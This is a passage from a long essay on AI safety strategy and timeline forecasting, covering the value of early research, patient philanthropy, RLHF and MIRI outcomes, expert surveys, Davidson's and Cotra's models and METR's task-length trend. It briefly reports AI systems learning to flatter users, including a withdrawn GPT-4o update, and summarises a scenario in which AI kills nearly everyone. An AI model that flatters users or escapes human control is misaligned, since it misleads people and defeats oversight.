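Shlegeris's numbers multiply to about 14 percent, which he said was somewhat lower than his actual enthusiasm for the work. Alexander's five premises had come to 21 percent, but he was asking whether people in general should start, while Shlegeris was asking whether one particular person was doing the right work. Shlegeris admitted that his third number was more a discount for working early than a probability. He thought many safety researchers would say that research in the year somebody builds AGI is five or ten times as important as research now, which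 is close to Ord's figure.

He took two objections to early work seriously. One is that problems tend to solve themselves. Nobody needs to campaign for enough food on the first spaceship to Mars, because the people who build it won't want the crew to starve. The other is that thinking ahead is very hard. He could name only one case of people solving a technical problem some twenty years before it arose, which was encryption that a quantum computer could not break. He suspected that the cryptographers had done it because they enjoyed the mathematics. In August 2024, the American standards agency NIST published its first finished standards for such encryption, before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the ordinary kind. However, the cryptographers knew fairly precisely what a quantum computer would be able to do, and a student in the audience pointed out that nobody knew this about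 AGI.

Shlegeris's main reply was that people can work on an easier version of a problem before the real one exists. He gave the example of an infinitely fast computer on a USB stick that can do anything machine learning can do. He didn't know how he would use it safely to design a drug. If people can't solve that problem with a perfect machine, they are unlikely to solve it with an imperfect one, and they can work on the perfect-machine version today. He also compared AI with the control software for a satellite armed with nuclear weapons. Programmers who think about security from the start make design choices that let them prove the system secure, and those choices are very hard to add at the end.

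Shlegeris gave another reason, which he called lame, although it is the same as Ord's growth effect. Even if research now is worth a tenth of research later, a field needs people, and they have to do something in the meantime. A student worried that a movement that started too early might fizzle out and be harder to revive. Shlegeris agreed that the danger was real and said some people thought MIRI had already put serious researchers off the subject.

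The fourth step depends mostly on how much extra money and time a safe design takes. Shlegeris thought developers would probably use one if it cost 10 percent more and took a day to understand. He was much more worried about a world in which the unsafe system costs $10 billion and the safe one costs $100 billion or takes three years longer. If the fourth probability fell from 70 to 20 percent, the product would fall from 14 to 4 percent. Early work that makes a safety method cheaper or faster to use can therefore be worth as much as early work that discovers one.

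### Keep the money and spend it later

If growth is so valuable, a donor could invest the money and give later. The economist Philip Trammell argued for this in a podcast interview, published by Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) as *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' ...* At a return of 7 percent a year, money doubles about every decade, so a donor who waits a century has roughly a thousand times as much to give. Later donors will also know more. Two hundred years ago nobody could have chosen to fund anti-malarial bed nets, because nobody knew how malaria spread. And the present is unlikely to be the time when money can do the most good, because there will be so many other times to give.

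Money grows less over the 30 years that Ord had in mind, about fourfold at a 5 percent return and nearly eightfold at 7 percent. With a 1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that nobody can prevent and that wipes out the fund, its expected value still more than triples at a 5 percent return. But if spending money now could reduce the risk, that is a reason to spend now, and Trammell agreed.

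His larger concession was that if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, was coming within about a decade, donors had an important and fleeting opportunity and should take it. If it was further off, he thought the choice was unclear. So the case for patience depends on when transformative AI will arrive, which is the same question that patience was supposed to help people cope with.

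The interviewers also raised serial depth, the problem that some work has to be done in sequence. Trammell answered that most of this is diminishing returns (a hundred times as many workers don't do a hundred times as much in a year), which his reasoning already allowed for. Robert Wiblin replied that if the critical moment is 30 to 50 years away, some of the work has to begin well before it. Trammell accepted this, but thought it justified spending only a small fraction of the money each year. That seems right if the early steps are cheap, as the first steps of research often are.

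Waiting to spend also works best when someone else is paying for current work. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, models two funders of the same public good, one more patient than the other. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything up to a certain date and the patient one pays for everything after it. The paper isn't about AI. AI safety had few impatient funders to rely on in 2018, when perhaps a hundred people worked in the field.

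Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?* presents a newer form of the argument. In it, the philosopher Will MacAskill and Tom Davidson suggest that donors who take transformative AI seriously could multiply their money 10 to 100 times by investing it. They would then spend most of it during the intelligence explosion, when AI systems could do the work that charities now struggle to hire people for. MacAskill worries that the plan would fail if giving money away well also has serial depth, meaning that it takes years of practical experience that no amount of AI thinking can shorten.

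Carol N (2026), in *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion*, argues that a large donor should give 30 to 50 percent of the budget before the end of 2029, compared with the roughly 5 percent she reports from MacAskill's draft. One of her reasons is that total funding will grow faster than any investment, because future donors who believe in AI already own shares in it. Suppose a donor's investment grows tenfold while total yearly giving grows twentyfold, and the good done each year rises with the logarithm of that year's giving. A dollar given later then does a twentieth as much good as a dollar given today, so the donor's ten dollars do half as much good as the original dollar would have done.

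### What the early work turned into

Some of the work from these years has now been used on the systems it was meant for, or at least on their predecessors. The clearest success is learning from human preferences. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which they preferred. One network learned to predict the answers, and the robot's program learned to do what that network rated highly. After about 900 comparisons the robot could do a backflip, a task for which nobody had written down a goal.

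In 2022, OpenAI used the same method to train language models to follow instructions. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times its size, and OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT later that year. The method came from specific research done well before its main use, the kind of research Ord had expected to be worth little. Its success also supports Garfinkel's remark that machines can learn behaviour too subtle for anyone to specify.

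The value of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) for safety is harder to judge, because it also made language models much easier to sell. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published in January 2023, Christiano wrote that he still stood behind his reasons for doing the work and was not persuaded by arguments that it had done net harm. He added that progress with the method is not automatically progress on safety. He was judging his own research, but there is outside support for this last point. A system that learns from approval can learn to flatter, and in April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users.

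MIRI's research in the same period did much worse. In December 2020, eleven months after Shlegeris's talk, MIRI announced that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, meaning that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. MIRI had kept most of the work private, so outsiders can't check how much of it is still useful. In January 2024 it put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI's verdict on the programme is more credible than most because it had every reason to judge its own work more kindly, and the verdict suggests that 50 percent was a generous figure for Shlegeris's fifth step. The comparison with secure software has also fitted language models badly. Developers train these models and then try to find out what they have learned, so programmers have no early chance to choose a structure that is easy to verify.

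Both projects were early, specific and uncertain, so Ord's distinction between specific research and building capacity does not explain why only one remained useful. Christiano's group worked with existing neural networks, which turned out to be the technology that grew. That is a useful hint for later researchers, but it was much less obvious in 2014, when a careful person could have expected human-level AI to come from a different technology.

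The founding of AI governance as a field is closer to what Ord recommended. In 2018 the Future of Humanity Institute set up a programme under the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who published a research agenda on questions such as how states might compete over AI and what they could agree on. Georgetown University opened its Center for Security and Emerging Technology the next year. Its first director, Jason Matheny, moved to the White House in 2021. Researchers at the centre had recommended limits on exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and the American government imposed such limits in October 2022, though it may well have done so without their advice. When governments suddenly wanted advice on AI after ChatGPT, they could turn to people who had studied the subject for several years and could not have been trained in a few months. Garfinkel, who had been unwilling to recommend policies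 in 2018 but wanted more expertise, later became director of the organisation that grew out of Dafoe's programme.

A donor who followed the case for patience in 2014 and invested in American shares would have more than tripled their money by 2024, counting dividends. But spending on AI safety, which started from a very small base, grew by a much larger factor over the same period. If the good done each year rises with the logarithm of spending, a dollar given in 2014 did more good than investing it and giving the proceeds in 2024 would have done. Early donations also paid for some of the first researchers in the field, which a larger gift in 2024 could not have done.

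Ord's figures also assumed 25 to 35 years of preparation, a range he widened in a 2026 essay on planning with broad timelines. If human-level AI arrives in the 2040s, the people who joined in 2015 will have completed their training and worked for two decades before then. But a student who joins in 2026 may not finish a doctorate in time if the laboratory leaders who predict the earliest arrival are right.

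## 2016–2022: from "within a century" to probabilities for each year

When Cotton-Barratt compared work aimed at early and late arrival of human-level AI in 2015, he needed the probability of each and had to ask his colleagues to guess. Knowing that AI would arrive "within a century" would not have helped, because the harm done by a delay depends on the chance that AI arrives in a particular stretch of years. Planners therefore needed to know how the probability builds up year by year. Over the next few years, researchers tried to estimate this by asking AI experts, by counting how long people had already been trying to build human-level AI, and by estimating how much computing it would take.

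### Asking the people who build it

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a mid-2016 survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. The survey went to 1,634 people, and 352 replied. Most of them forecast when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Some gave the years by which they thought its chance of arriving would reach 10, 50 and 90 percent, and others gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 25 and 50 years.

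The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached a 10 percent probability after 9 years and 50 percent after 45. Respondents disagreed widely. The average for those who had been undergraduates in Asia reached 50 percent after 30 years, compared with 74 years for those who had been undergraduates in North America. More senior and more widely cited respondents did not give noticeably different dates from the rest.

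A smaller group, chosen at random, estimated when machines could be built to carry out every occupation, rather than every task, better and more cheaply than people. Their average probability reached 50 percent only after 122 years. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the date for occupations should not be later than the date for tasks, let alone 77 years later. The question was only about whether the machines could be built, although people sometimes describe full automation of labour as requiring that employers use them. Perhaps respondents thought of nurses and judges when they read "occupation" and of benchmarks when they read "task".

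The survey contains a similar inconsistency about AI research. Respondents expected machines to need 80 to 124 years to be able to do an AI researcher's job, depending on where the respondents had studied, although that job is also made up of tasks. This matters for the argument about self-improvement, because AI that speeds up AI research would have its effect long before anyone automated surgery or plumbing.

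AI Impacts repeated the survey twice with almost identical questions, as it explains in its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) compares the original survey and both repeats. Other researchers ran a survey in 2019, but they changed the definitions, so its results are hard to compare with the others.

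| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who took part | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Every task, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Every task, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Every job, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| Every job, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

Between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, the date by which researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task moved 13 years closer. It is reassuring that researchers changed their minds when the evidence changed, though less so given that one product, built with methods they already knew about, could move their forecasts so far.

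The table also shows why a planner needs more than one date. Suppose a funder must choose between starting a 15-year programme in 2016 and starting it in 2026. The delay does harm only if AI arrives between 2031 and 2041. If the probability in the 2016 survey rises evenly from 10 percent in 2025 to 50 percent in 2061, the chance of arrival in that decade is about 11 percent. The same calculation with the 2023 answers gives 20 percent. The estimated risk from the delay nearly doubled, even though the 10 percent date was two years later in the 2023 survey and both surveys are compatible with "probably within a century".

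### Whether experts can know

In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala had given reasons to distrust dates like these. They examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, going back to the 1950s. More than a third put its arrival 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts gave much the same spread of dates as amateurs, and predictions that had already failed looked much like those still open. Armstrong and Sotala found no support for the popular suspicion that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying. Their explanation for the poor predictions was that people become expert at judging something when they get quick feedback on their mistakes, which nobody gets from predicting an event decades away.

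This criticism only partly applies to the surveys. Most predictions in the 2012 collection came from people who had chosen to make one in public, whereas a survey also reaches people who had not. The distance to the 50 percent date also changed, from 45 years in 2016 to 38 in 2022 and 24 in 2023. But the point about feedback still applies, and the contradictory answers about tasks and jobs are what one would expect from people with no practised method of answering.

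Grace and colleagues replied that averages of many guesses usually beat individual ones, and that long-run progress in many technologies has been surprisingly regular even though single breakthroughs come irregularly. They also asked about 32 nearer milestones, which would allow some forecasts to be checked sooner. Respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026, but language models were writing passable ones by the end of 2022, so the experts were too cautious at least on this point.

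The surveys are reasonable evidence against certainty. If a large share of AI researchers think there is a fair chance of human-level AI within 30 years, somebody who puts that chance near zero needs a good reason. The surveys are much weaker evidence for its arrival in any particular year.

### Counting the years of failure

Tom Davidson, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to do without expert opinion. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), he imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and heard only how much effort was going into the research and that it had not yet succeeded. He asked what that person should have believed about AGI in 2021. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, for no more money.

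The simplest answer uses a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Treat each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and suppose that at the start every value of that chance is equally likely. After *n* failures in a row, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(*n* + 2). From 1956 to 2020 there were 64 failures, so the chance for the following year was 1 in 66. If that year failed too, the next would have a chance of 1 in 67, and so on. The chance of failing every year until 2100 is therefore

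65/66 × 66/67 × 67/68 × … × 144/145 = 65/145 ≈ 45 percent

Nearly everything cancels. The chance of AGI by 2100 is the remaining 55 percent, and the same method gives 20 percent by 2036.

Davidson thought these figures much too high because the rule, applied in 1956 before any failures, gives a 50 percent chance of success in the first year of research and 91 percent in the first ten. The rule's results also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long a trial lasts. If each trial is a month instead of a year, the chance of success in the first ten years rises to 99 percent.

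He therefore let the first-year chance be smaller. If it is 1 in *N*, and *n* years have failed, the chance of success within the next *m* years is

*m* / (*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

Laplace's rule is the case where *N* is 2. With *N* at 300, the chance by 2100 is 80/(300 + 64 + 80 − 1), or 18 percent. The 2036 column below matches the figures in Davidson's report, and the other two columns use the same formula.

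| Chance of success in the first year | Within the first 10 years of research | By 2036, after failure to 2020 | By 2100, after failure to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 (Laplace) | 91% | 20% | 55% |
| 1 in 50 | 17% | 12% | 41% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 9% | 33% |
| 1 in 300 | 3% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.5% | 7% |

The two estimates differ only because they start from different beliefs about the chance of success before the research began. After 64 years without success, Laplace's estimate of the yearly chance falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 66. The more cautious estimate falls only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364, because someone who expected the work to take centuries learns little from those failures.

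Davidson therefore concluded that the many failed predictions from Good onwards are not strong evidence that AGI is still far off, although many people treat them that way. In his framework, anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent had to have believed from the beginning that it would probably take hundreds or thousands of years.

To choose the first-year chance, he looked at how long comparable efforts had taken. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, in a median of 75 years. Because successes are easier to remember than failures, he assumed a lower success rate than the list suggested. He gave a serious field a 25 percent chance of reaching such a goal within a century, which implies a first-year chance of about 1 in 300. Mathematicians have solved about 1 in 170 notable open conjectures a year, but he thought this the least relevant comparison.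 He called all these arguments fairly weak and accepted any first-year chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100.

His final estimate was 8 percent by 2036 and 20 percent by 2100, compared with 4 percent and 18 percent from the simple formula. The 2036 estimate doubled because he also counted trials by growth in research effort and, separately, by growth in the computing used for the largest AI systems, both of which were rising quickly. The three ways of counting gave 4, 8 and 15 percent by 2036. He gave each a weight of 30 percent and kept 10 percent for the possibility that AGI is impossible, so the combined estimate was 0.3 × (4 + 8 + 15), or about 8 percent.

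A reader of the explainer *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* objected that the method was useless because AI research never had a clear "first trial". Davidson's answer to this kind of objection was that nobody has to take the trials literally. The formula is a way to write down an opinion about how much effort the whole project might need, and people can judge directly whether that opinion is sensible.

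A more serious limitation, which he acknowledged, is that the method ignores all evidence about how close researchers are to human-level AI. Applying it again at the end of 2026, with six more years without success and a first-year chance of 1 in 300, gives a chance of only 2.6 percent for the following ten years. The result would be the same if language models did not exist. The method therefore provides a starting estimate, which should then be revised using evidence from actual AI systems.

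### Pricing the computation

Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, released her forecast in *Draft report on AI timelines* in September 2020, warning that the numbers were still in flux. She estimated how much computing it would take to train transformative AI and when somebody would be able to afford it. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* describes the main assumption as treating computing power as a key bottleneck to AI progress.

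Moravec and Kurzweil had estimated only the computation needed to run a mind, but Cotra wanted to estimate the computation needed to produce one. She used biology to set several reference points, or anchors, measured in FLOP.

The lowest anchor is the computing a brain does while a child grows up. Joe Carlsmith, a colleague of Cotra's, had estimated that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would probably be enough to match what a brain does. Over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds, that comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had already taken about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The highest anchor is the computing done by all the nervous systems in the history of evolution, which Cotra put at 10⁴¹ FLOP.

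Cotra put most of her weight on the enormous range between these extremes. An artificial neural network that does as much computing per second as a brain would use 10¹⁵ FLOP for every second that a training example lasts. Her middle estimate was that such a network might need about 2 × 10¹³ examples. If an average example lasts half a minute, the total is about 10³⁰ FLOP. But some skills may require longer examples, because nobody can tell whether a business plan was good half a minute after the system writes it. Examples that last a thousand times longer, about nine hours, bring the total to 10³³, and examples of about a year bring it to 10³⁶. Another anchor used the amount of information in the human genome to set the size of the network. Cotra gave the anchors 90 percent of the weight together and kept 10 percent for the possibility that all of them were too low.

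She then projected what people could afford. Spending on the largest training run would reach about $1 billion by 2025 and keep growing until it was limited by the size of the economy. A dollar bought 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020, and that amount would double about every two and a half years. Better algorithms would halve the computing needed for a given result at about the same pace. Thirty years contain 12 such doublings, or a factor of about 4,000 each for hardware and algorithms. By 2050 a run costing $100 billion would therefore be worth

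10¹¹ × 10¹⁷ × 4,000 × 4,000 ≈ 10³⁵ FLOP

by the standards of 2020. That is well past the anchor with nine-hour examples but short of the one with year-long examples.

Cotra later wrote in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* that she had given transformative AI about a 15 percent chance of arriving by 2036, with a median of about 2050. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* collects the figures for three settings of her model.

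| Setting | By 2036 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 2% | 60% |
| Best guess | 18% | 80% |
| Aggressive | 45% | 90% |

Within a year of each other, Davidson and Cotra, who worked at the same foundation, gave probabilities of 20 and 80 percent for roughly the same event by 2100. These estimates do not really conflict, because Davidson asked what to believe without knowing anything about brains or the price of chips, while Cotra used that information. Readers should end up closer to Cotra's figure if they think her anchors are relevant, and stay near Davidson's if they think the anchors are arbitrary.

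In August 2022 Cotra moved her median to about 2040 and raised the chance by 2036 to 35 percent, mainly because she had changed what she was forecasting. She had pictured a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker can do, especially in science. She now thought that automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon automate the rest. Programming also gives quick feedback, which made the anchors that require less training compute more plausible. Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and she had found that her starting figure for FLOP per dollar was nearly ten times too low. However, new results suggested that a network as large as a brain would need more data than she had assumed, which was a reason to expect a later date.

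Cotra's new forecast gave transformative AI a 35 percent chance of arriving by 2036, 50 percent by 2040 and 60 percent by 2050. That adds almost 4 percentage points a year in the late 2030s, but only 1 point a year in the 2040s. A reader commenting on *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* thought this drop was too steep, because nobody can know exactly when progress would level off. Cotra answered that spending on training was growing very fast from a low base and could not do so forever, so if the boom ended without transformative AI, each later year would add less probability. Both points seem right, and a more gradual drop would be consistent with both.

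### Objections to the anchors

In late 2021 Yudkowsky argued against the whole approach, on the grounds that evolution and computer engineering use computation so differently that the amount used by one is almost no help in estimating the amount used by the other. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would infer that the first AGI will too. He expected people to find new methods before 2050 that would make the calculation irrelevant.

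He also noticed that a median of 2050, published in 2020, was exactly thirty years away, the distance that Vinge's critic Charles Platt had mocked in the 1990s. Scott Alexander took up the point in his review, Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*. In a passage that the wiki page *Bio Anchors* reproduces, he admits that he had counted similar dates from surveys and forecasting sites in Cotra's favour, then wonders whether all of them had adjusted their numbers for the same bad reason.

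Holden Karnofsky, who helped to run Open Philanthropy, defended the report on his blog, Cold Takes. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he had called it the forecast he found most informative. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but thought the method could still set limits. For instance, it would be surprising if engineers needed more computation than all of evolution, so if that amount becomes affordable this century, AI probably arrives before then, by whatever method. A new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected would bring the date forward, so the upper limit would still hold.

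This is a good defence of the claim about the century but not of the 15 percent probability by 2036, because that figure depends on which of the lower anchors is right.

The forum post *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that the economist David Roodman objected to the way Cotra combined the anchors. The anchors are rival answers to one question. If growing up is the right comparison, evolution is wrong by 17 orders of magnitude, and averaging the two provides no evidence about which to believe. Cotra's weights honestly expressed her uncertainty, but another careful person could choose very different ones. One reader who changed the settings he disagreed with in her spreadsheet got a median of around 2030.

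Another commenter on the 2022 update objected that governments tightly control nuclear power and human cloning, and could control chip factories too, since there are few of them and each costs billions. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, all these forecasts would look bad. Cotra had said that she did not model events that halt research. Her probabilities therefore assume, as Chalmers's premises do, that no defeater intervenes, and a planner has to lower them according to how likely a long halt seems.

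### What a tenth was enough to justify

Open Philanthropy wanted these reports because it had already acted on a forecast. In 2016 Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more, and he was much more confident that the chance was at least 1 percent. Because of this forecast, and because few other funders were interested, he made risks from AI a priority for the foundation. It gave about $5.5 million in 2016 to start a research centre under Russell at Berkeley, $30 million to OpenAI in 2017 and $55 million to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in 2019. By Astral Codex Ten's estimate, the foundation had $20 billion and probably supplied most of the money in the field.

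An invented example shows how it can make sense to prioritise something that has a 90 percent chance of not happening in time. Suppose that transformative AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, that if it arrives it has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster that kills a billion people, and that a programme of grants removes one hundredth of that danger. The programme then has a 1 in 10,000 chance (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01) of preventing the disaster, so it saves 100,000 lives on average. A donor who can save a life elsewhere for $5,000 should be willing to pay up to $500 million for it. If the chance of arrival is 1 percent, the limit falls to $50 million.

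The forecast therefore affects how much to spend more than whether to spend anything. The least supported number in the example is the hundredth of the danger that a research grant is assumed to remove, because nobody has measured this effect. Garfinkel's doubts about leverage apply to that number, and a better forecast would not resolve them.

In 2021 Karnofsky argued more broadly, in a series of essays, that this could be the most important century in history. Drawing on the surveys and both of his colleagues' reports, he now gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. He had in mind AI that could do essentially all the human work needed to speed up science and technology. Such systems could bring a very strange future within years instead of millennia, and the people or machines in charge at the time might permanently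 determine what that future is like.

One objection is that there are so many centuries that living in the most important one would be a remarkable coincidence. Trammell's case for patient giving starts from the same thought. Karnofsky replied that we already know we live in an unusual time. If the world economy grew by 2 percent a year for another 8,200 years, it would become more than 10⁷⁰ times as large, and 10⁷⁰ is more than the number of atoms in the galaxy. Growth at the present rate must therefore be brief, which makes it less surprising that something momentous would happen during it. This answers the objection about coincidence but does not show that the momentous thing will be AI.

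His practical advice was more modest than his title. He ended the series with a call to vigilance instead of a call to action, because he knew of few things people could do that were sure to help. He wanted readers to take the possibility seriously and put themselves in a position to act later. Ord had given similar advice in 2014, when he expected the decisive years to be further away.

### How the forecasts look from 2026

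Cotra's forecast has received the most scrutiny. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander credits her with expecting that progress would come from scale and that companies would spend enormously on data centres. He thinks her median of about 2050 no longer looks plausible, and attributes most of the error to one number.

That number was the rate at which better algorithms reduce the computing a task needs. Cotra had written that she had "done very little research" on it. Her main source was a study of image recognition, where the computing needed to match a 2012 network had halved every 16 months. She lengthened the halving time to two and a half years, because researchers can improve a narrow benchmark more easily than something nobody has built yet. Later work found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on an old, easy one,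 so her adjustment, though sensible on its face, went in the wrong direction.

Alexander relies on a 2025 analysis by John Crox, who compared the forecasts with data from Epoch. Cotra's assumptions implied that effective computing (the amount available, multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) would grow about 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Crossing a gap of 12 orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the first rate and 12 at the second. When Crox put the new figures into Davidson's later version of the model, which includes AI that speeds up AI research, the estimated date for AGI was 2030.

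The blogger Nostalgebraist had nearly found the fault earlier. He mainly objected that the model merely assumed Moore's law would continue, but he also noted that its forecast of algorithmic progress rested on one paper about image classifiers. In 2022, Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that Cotra had used fixed values for quantities like this. If she had used ranges, the model would have given more weight to early dates. According to Astral Codex Ten, it assigned less than 10 percent probability to timelines as short as those now common.

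It is too early to call the corrected result a success, because nobody has built AGI. So far, we know only that its estimate of 2030 falls within the range of current opinion, which Alexander puts at the late 2020s to the 2040s.

Karnofsky's 2016 estimate has held up better than the more elaborate forecasts, partly because he needed only a lower limit. Ten years later, few people who follow the field would call 10 percent by 2036 too high. Even a large change in the forecast had little effect on decisions. When Cotra moved her median ten years earlier in 2022, she noted that in theory more money should go to AI than to other causes. In practice, the foundation already wanted to spend more on AI than it could, because it had too few people to find and judge good grants, and training more would take years. She expected the main change in her own work to be recruiting people with less hesitation.

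## 2023 to mid-2026: planning when estimates run from a few years to a century

In 2016, Karnofsky wrote an 8,500-word post defending a 10 percent chance of advanced AI by 2036. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown and a former member of OpenAI's board, cited it in April 2025 as a sign of how bold such a claim used to be. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought human-level AI might arrive within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start preparing for it because preparation could take just as long. People with "long timelines" saw no evidence that it would arrive in the next 30 years and thought early work was a waste of time.

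Taking up a point of Toner's, Ord notes in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that by 2025 many defenders of long timelines expected human-level AI in 10 or 20 years. Dates that close had once counted as a reason to start preparing. The dispute continued, however, partly because people could shorten their timelines without changing their view of safety, as LeCun did.

A reader of Toner's post objected that long timelines had shortened only in technology circles. Two months earlier, somebody had asked a room of computational physicists whether AI could soon do their jobs. They laughed, and one answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader admitted that the physicists might not know the latest AI systems, but thought people in technology might know just as little about physics.

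### The range of dates

In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. A month later he added that it would almost certainly come by 2030.

That April, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander and three others. In it, a fictional company automates programming in early 2027, then automates AI research, and has superintelligence by the end of the year. In one ending the machines kill nearly everyone, and in the other the company slows down in time to keep control. According to Ord, 2027 had become an illustrative early case by the time they wrote it, but many news outlets reported it as a precise prediction.

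Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch, has a median estimate of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. He thinks AI still lacks several important abilities and that each will take far more computing power to achieve.

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It also surveyed superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. On Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, about 1,900 people have estimated when the first general AI system will arrive. The criteria for such a system include passing a long Turing test and being able to assemble a model car.

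| Forecaster | Date of forecast | What has to exist | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | January 2025 | AI smarter than almost all people at almost all things | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | 2026 | AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median 2030, 80% interval from 2027 to after 2050 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | One system that passes all the site's tests | October 2032 |
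| Ord | 2026 | AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress | Median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years |
| Erdil | 2025 | Full automation of remote work | Median 2045 |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | AI better than nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if it comes before 2100 |

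The forecast in the last row applies only if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists. The experts gave that an 80 percent chance, so their overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of that, or about 40 percent. The superforecasters' median, under the same condition, was 2047. The institute has also warned that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

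The estimates differ partly because they define human-level AI differently. A definition that includes assembling a model car requires robotics, which remote work doesn't. But Erdil and Kokotajlo both forecast work that a person could do at a computer, and their medians are still 15 years apart.

### The trend in task length

Many of the short estimates rely on a trend that METR measured. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues timed skilled people on about 170 tasks, most of them in software, that took from a few seconds to many hours. They had AI systems attempt the same tasks and fitted a curve to show how each system's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. A system's time horizon is the task length at which its curve crosses 50 percent. A horizon of one hour means that the system succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled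 person an hour, though the system itself may need only a few minutes.

Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's revised figures of January 2026, *Time Horizon 1.1*, put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026, METR evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more. In the January figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, while later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months.

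If the horizon doubles every *d* months from 16 hours in March 2026, the time until it reaches *H* hours is

months to wait = *d* × log₂(*H*/16)

This has the same form as the calculation that Moravec and Bostrom made with the speed of computers.

| Horizon | If it doubles every 7 months | If it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| A working month (167 hours) | Early 2028 | Spring 2027 |
| A working year (2,000 hours) | Spring 2030 | Summer 2028 |
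| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | Spring 2032 | Summer 2029 |

As with the estimates of the brain's computing power, the exact threshold matters little when the trend is fast. Setting it at a decade of work instead of a year makes the projected date only one or two years later. *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo and others, relied partly on this trend and assumed that each doubling would take less time than the last.

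However, METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long, so since the spring of 2026 nobody has been able to tell from its data whether the trend is continuing. A 50 percent success rate is also too low for most jobs. In the 2025 study, the horizon for 80 percent success was about a fifth as long, a lag of only nine months if the horizon doubles every four months. But many employers need a success rate closer to 99 percent, and METR's data can't be used to estimate the lag at that level.

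A larger doubt is that, unlike most work, the tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can usually score. In another 2025 experiment, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, and allowed AI tools on some tasks chosen at random. The programmers thought the tools had made them 20 percent faster, but the tasks took them 19 percent longer when AI tools were allowed. AI tools have improved a lot since then, so the 19 percent figure is out of date, but the experiment is still a good reason not to assume that a system with a one-month horizon could replace an employee for a month.

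### Planning for the whole range

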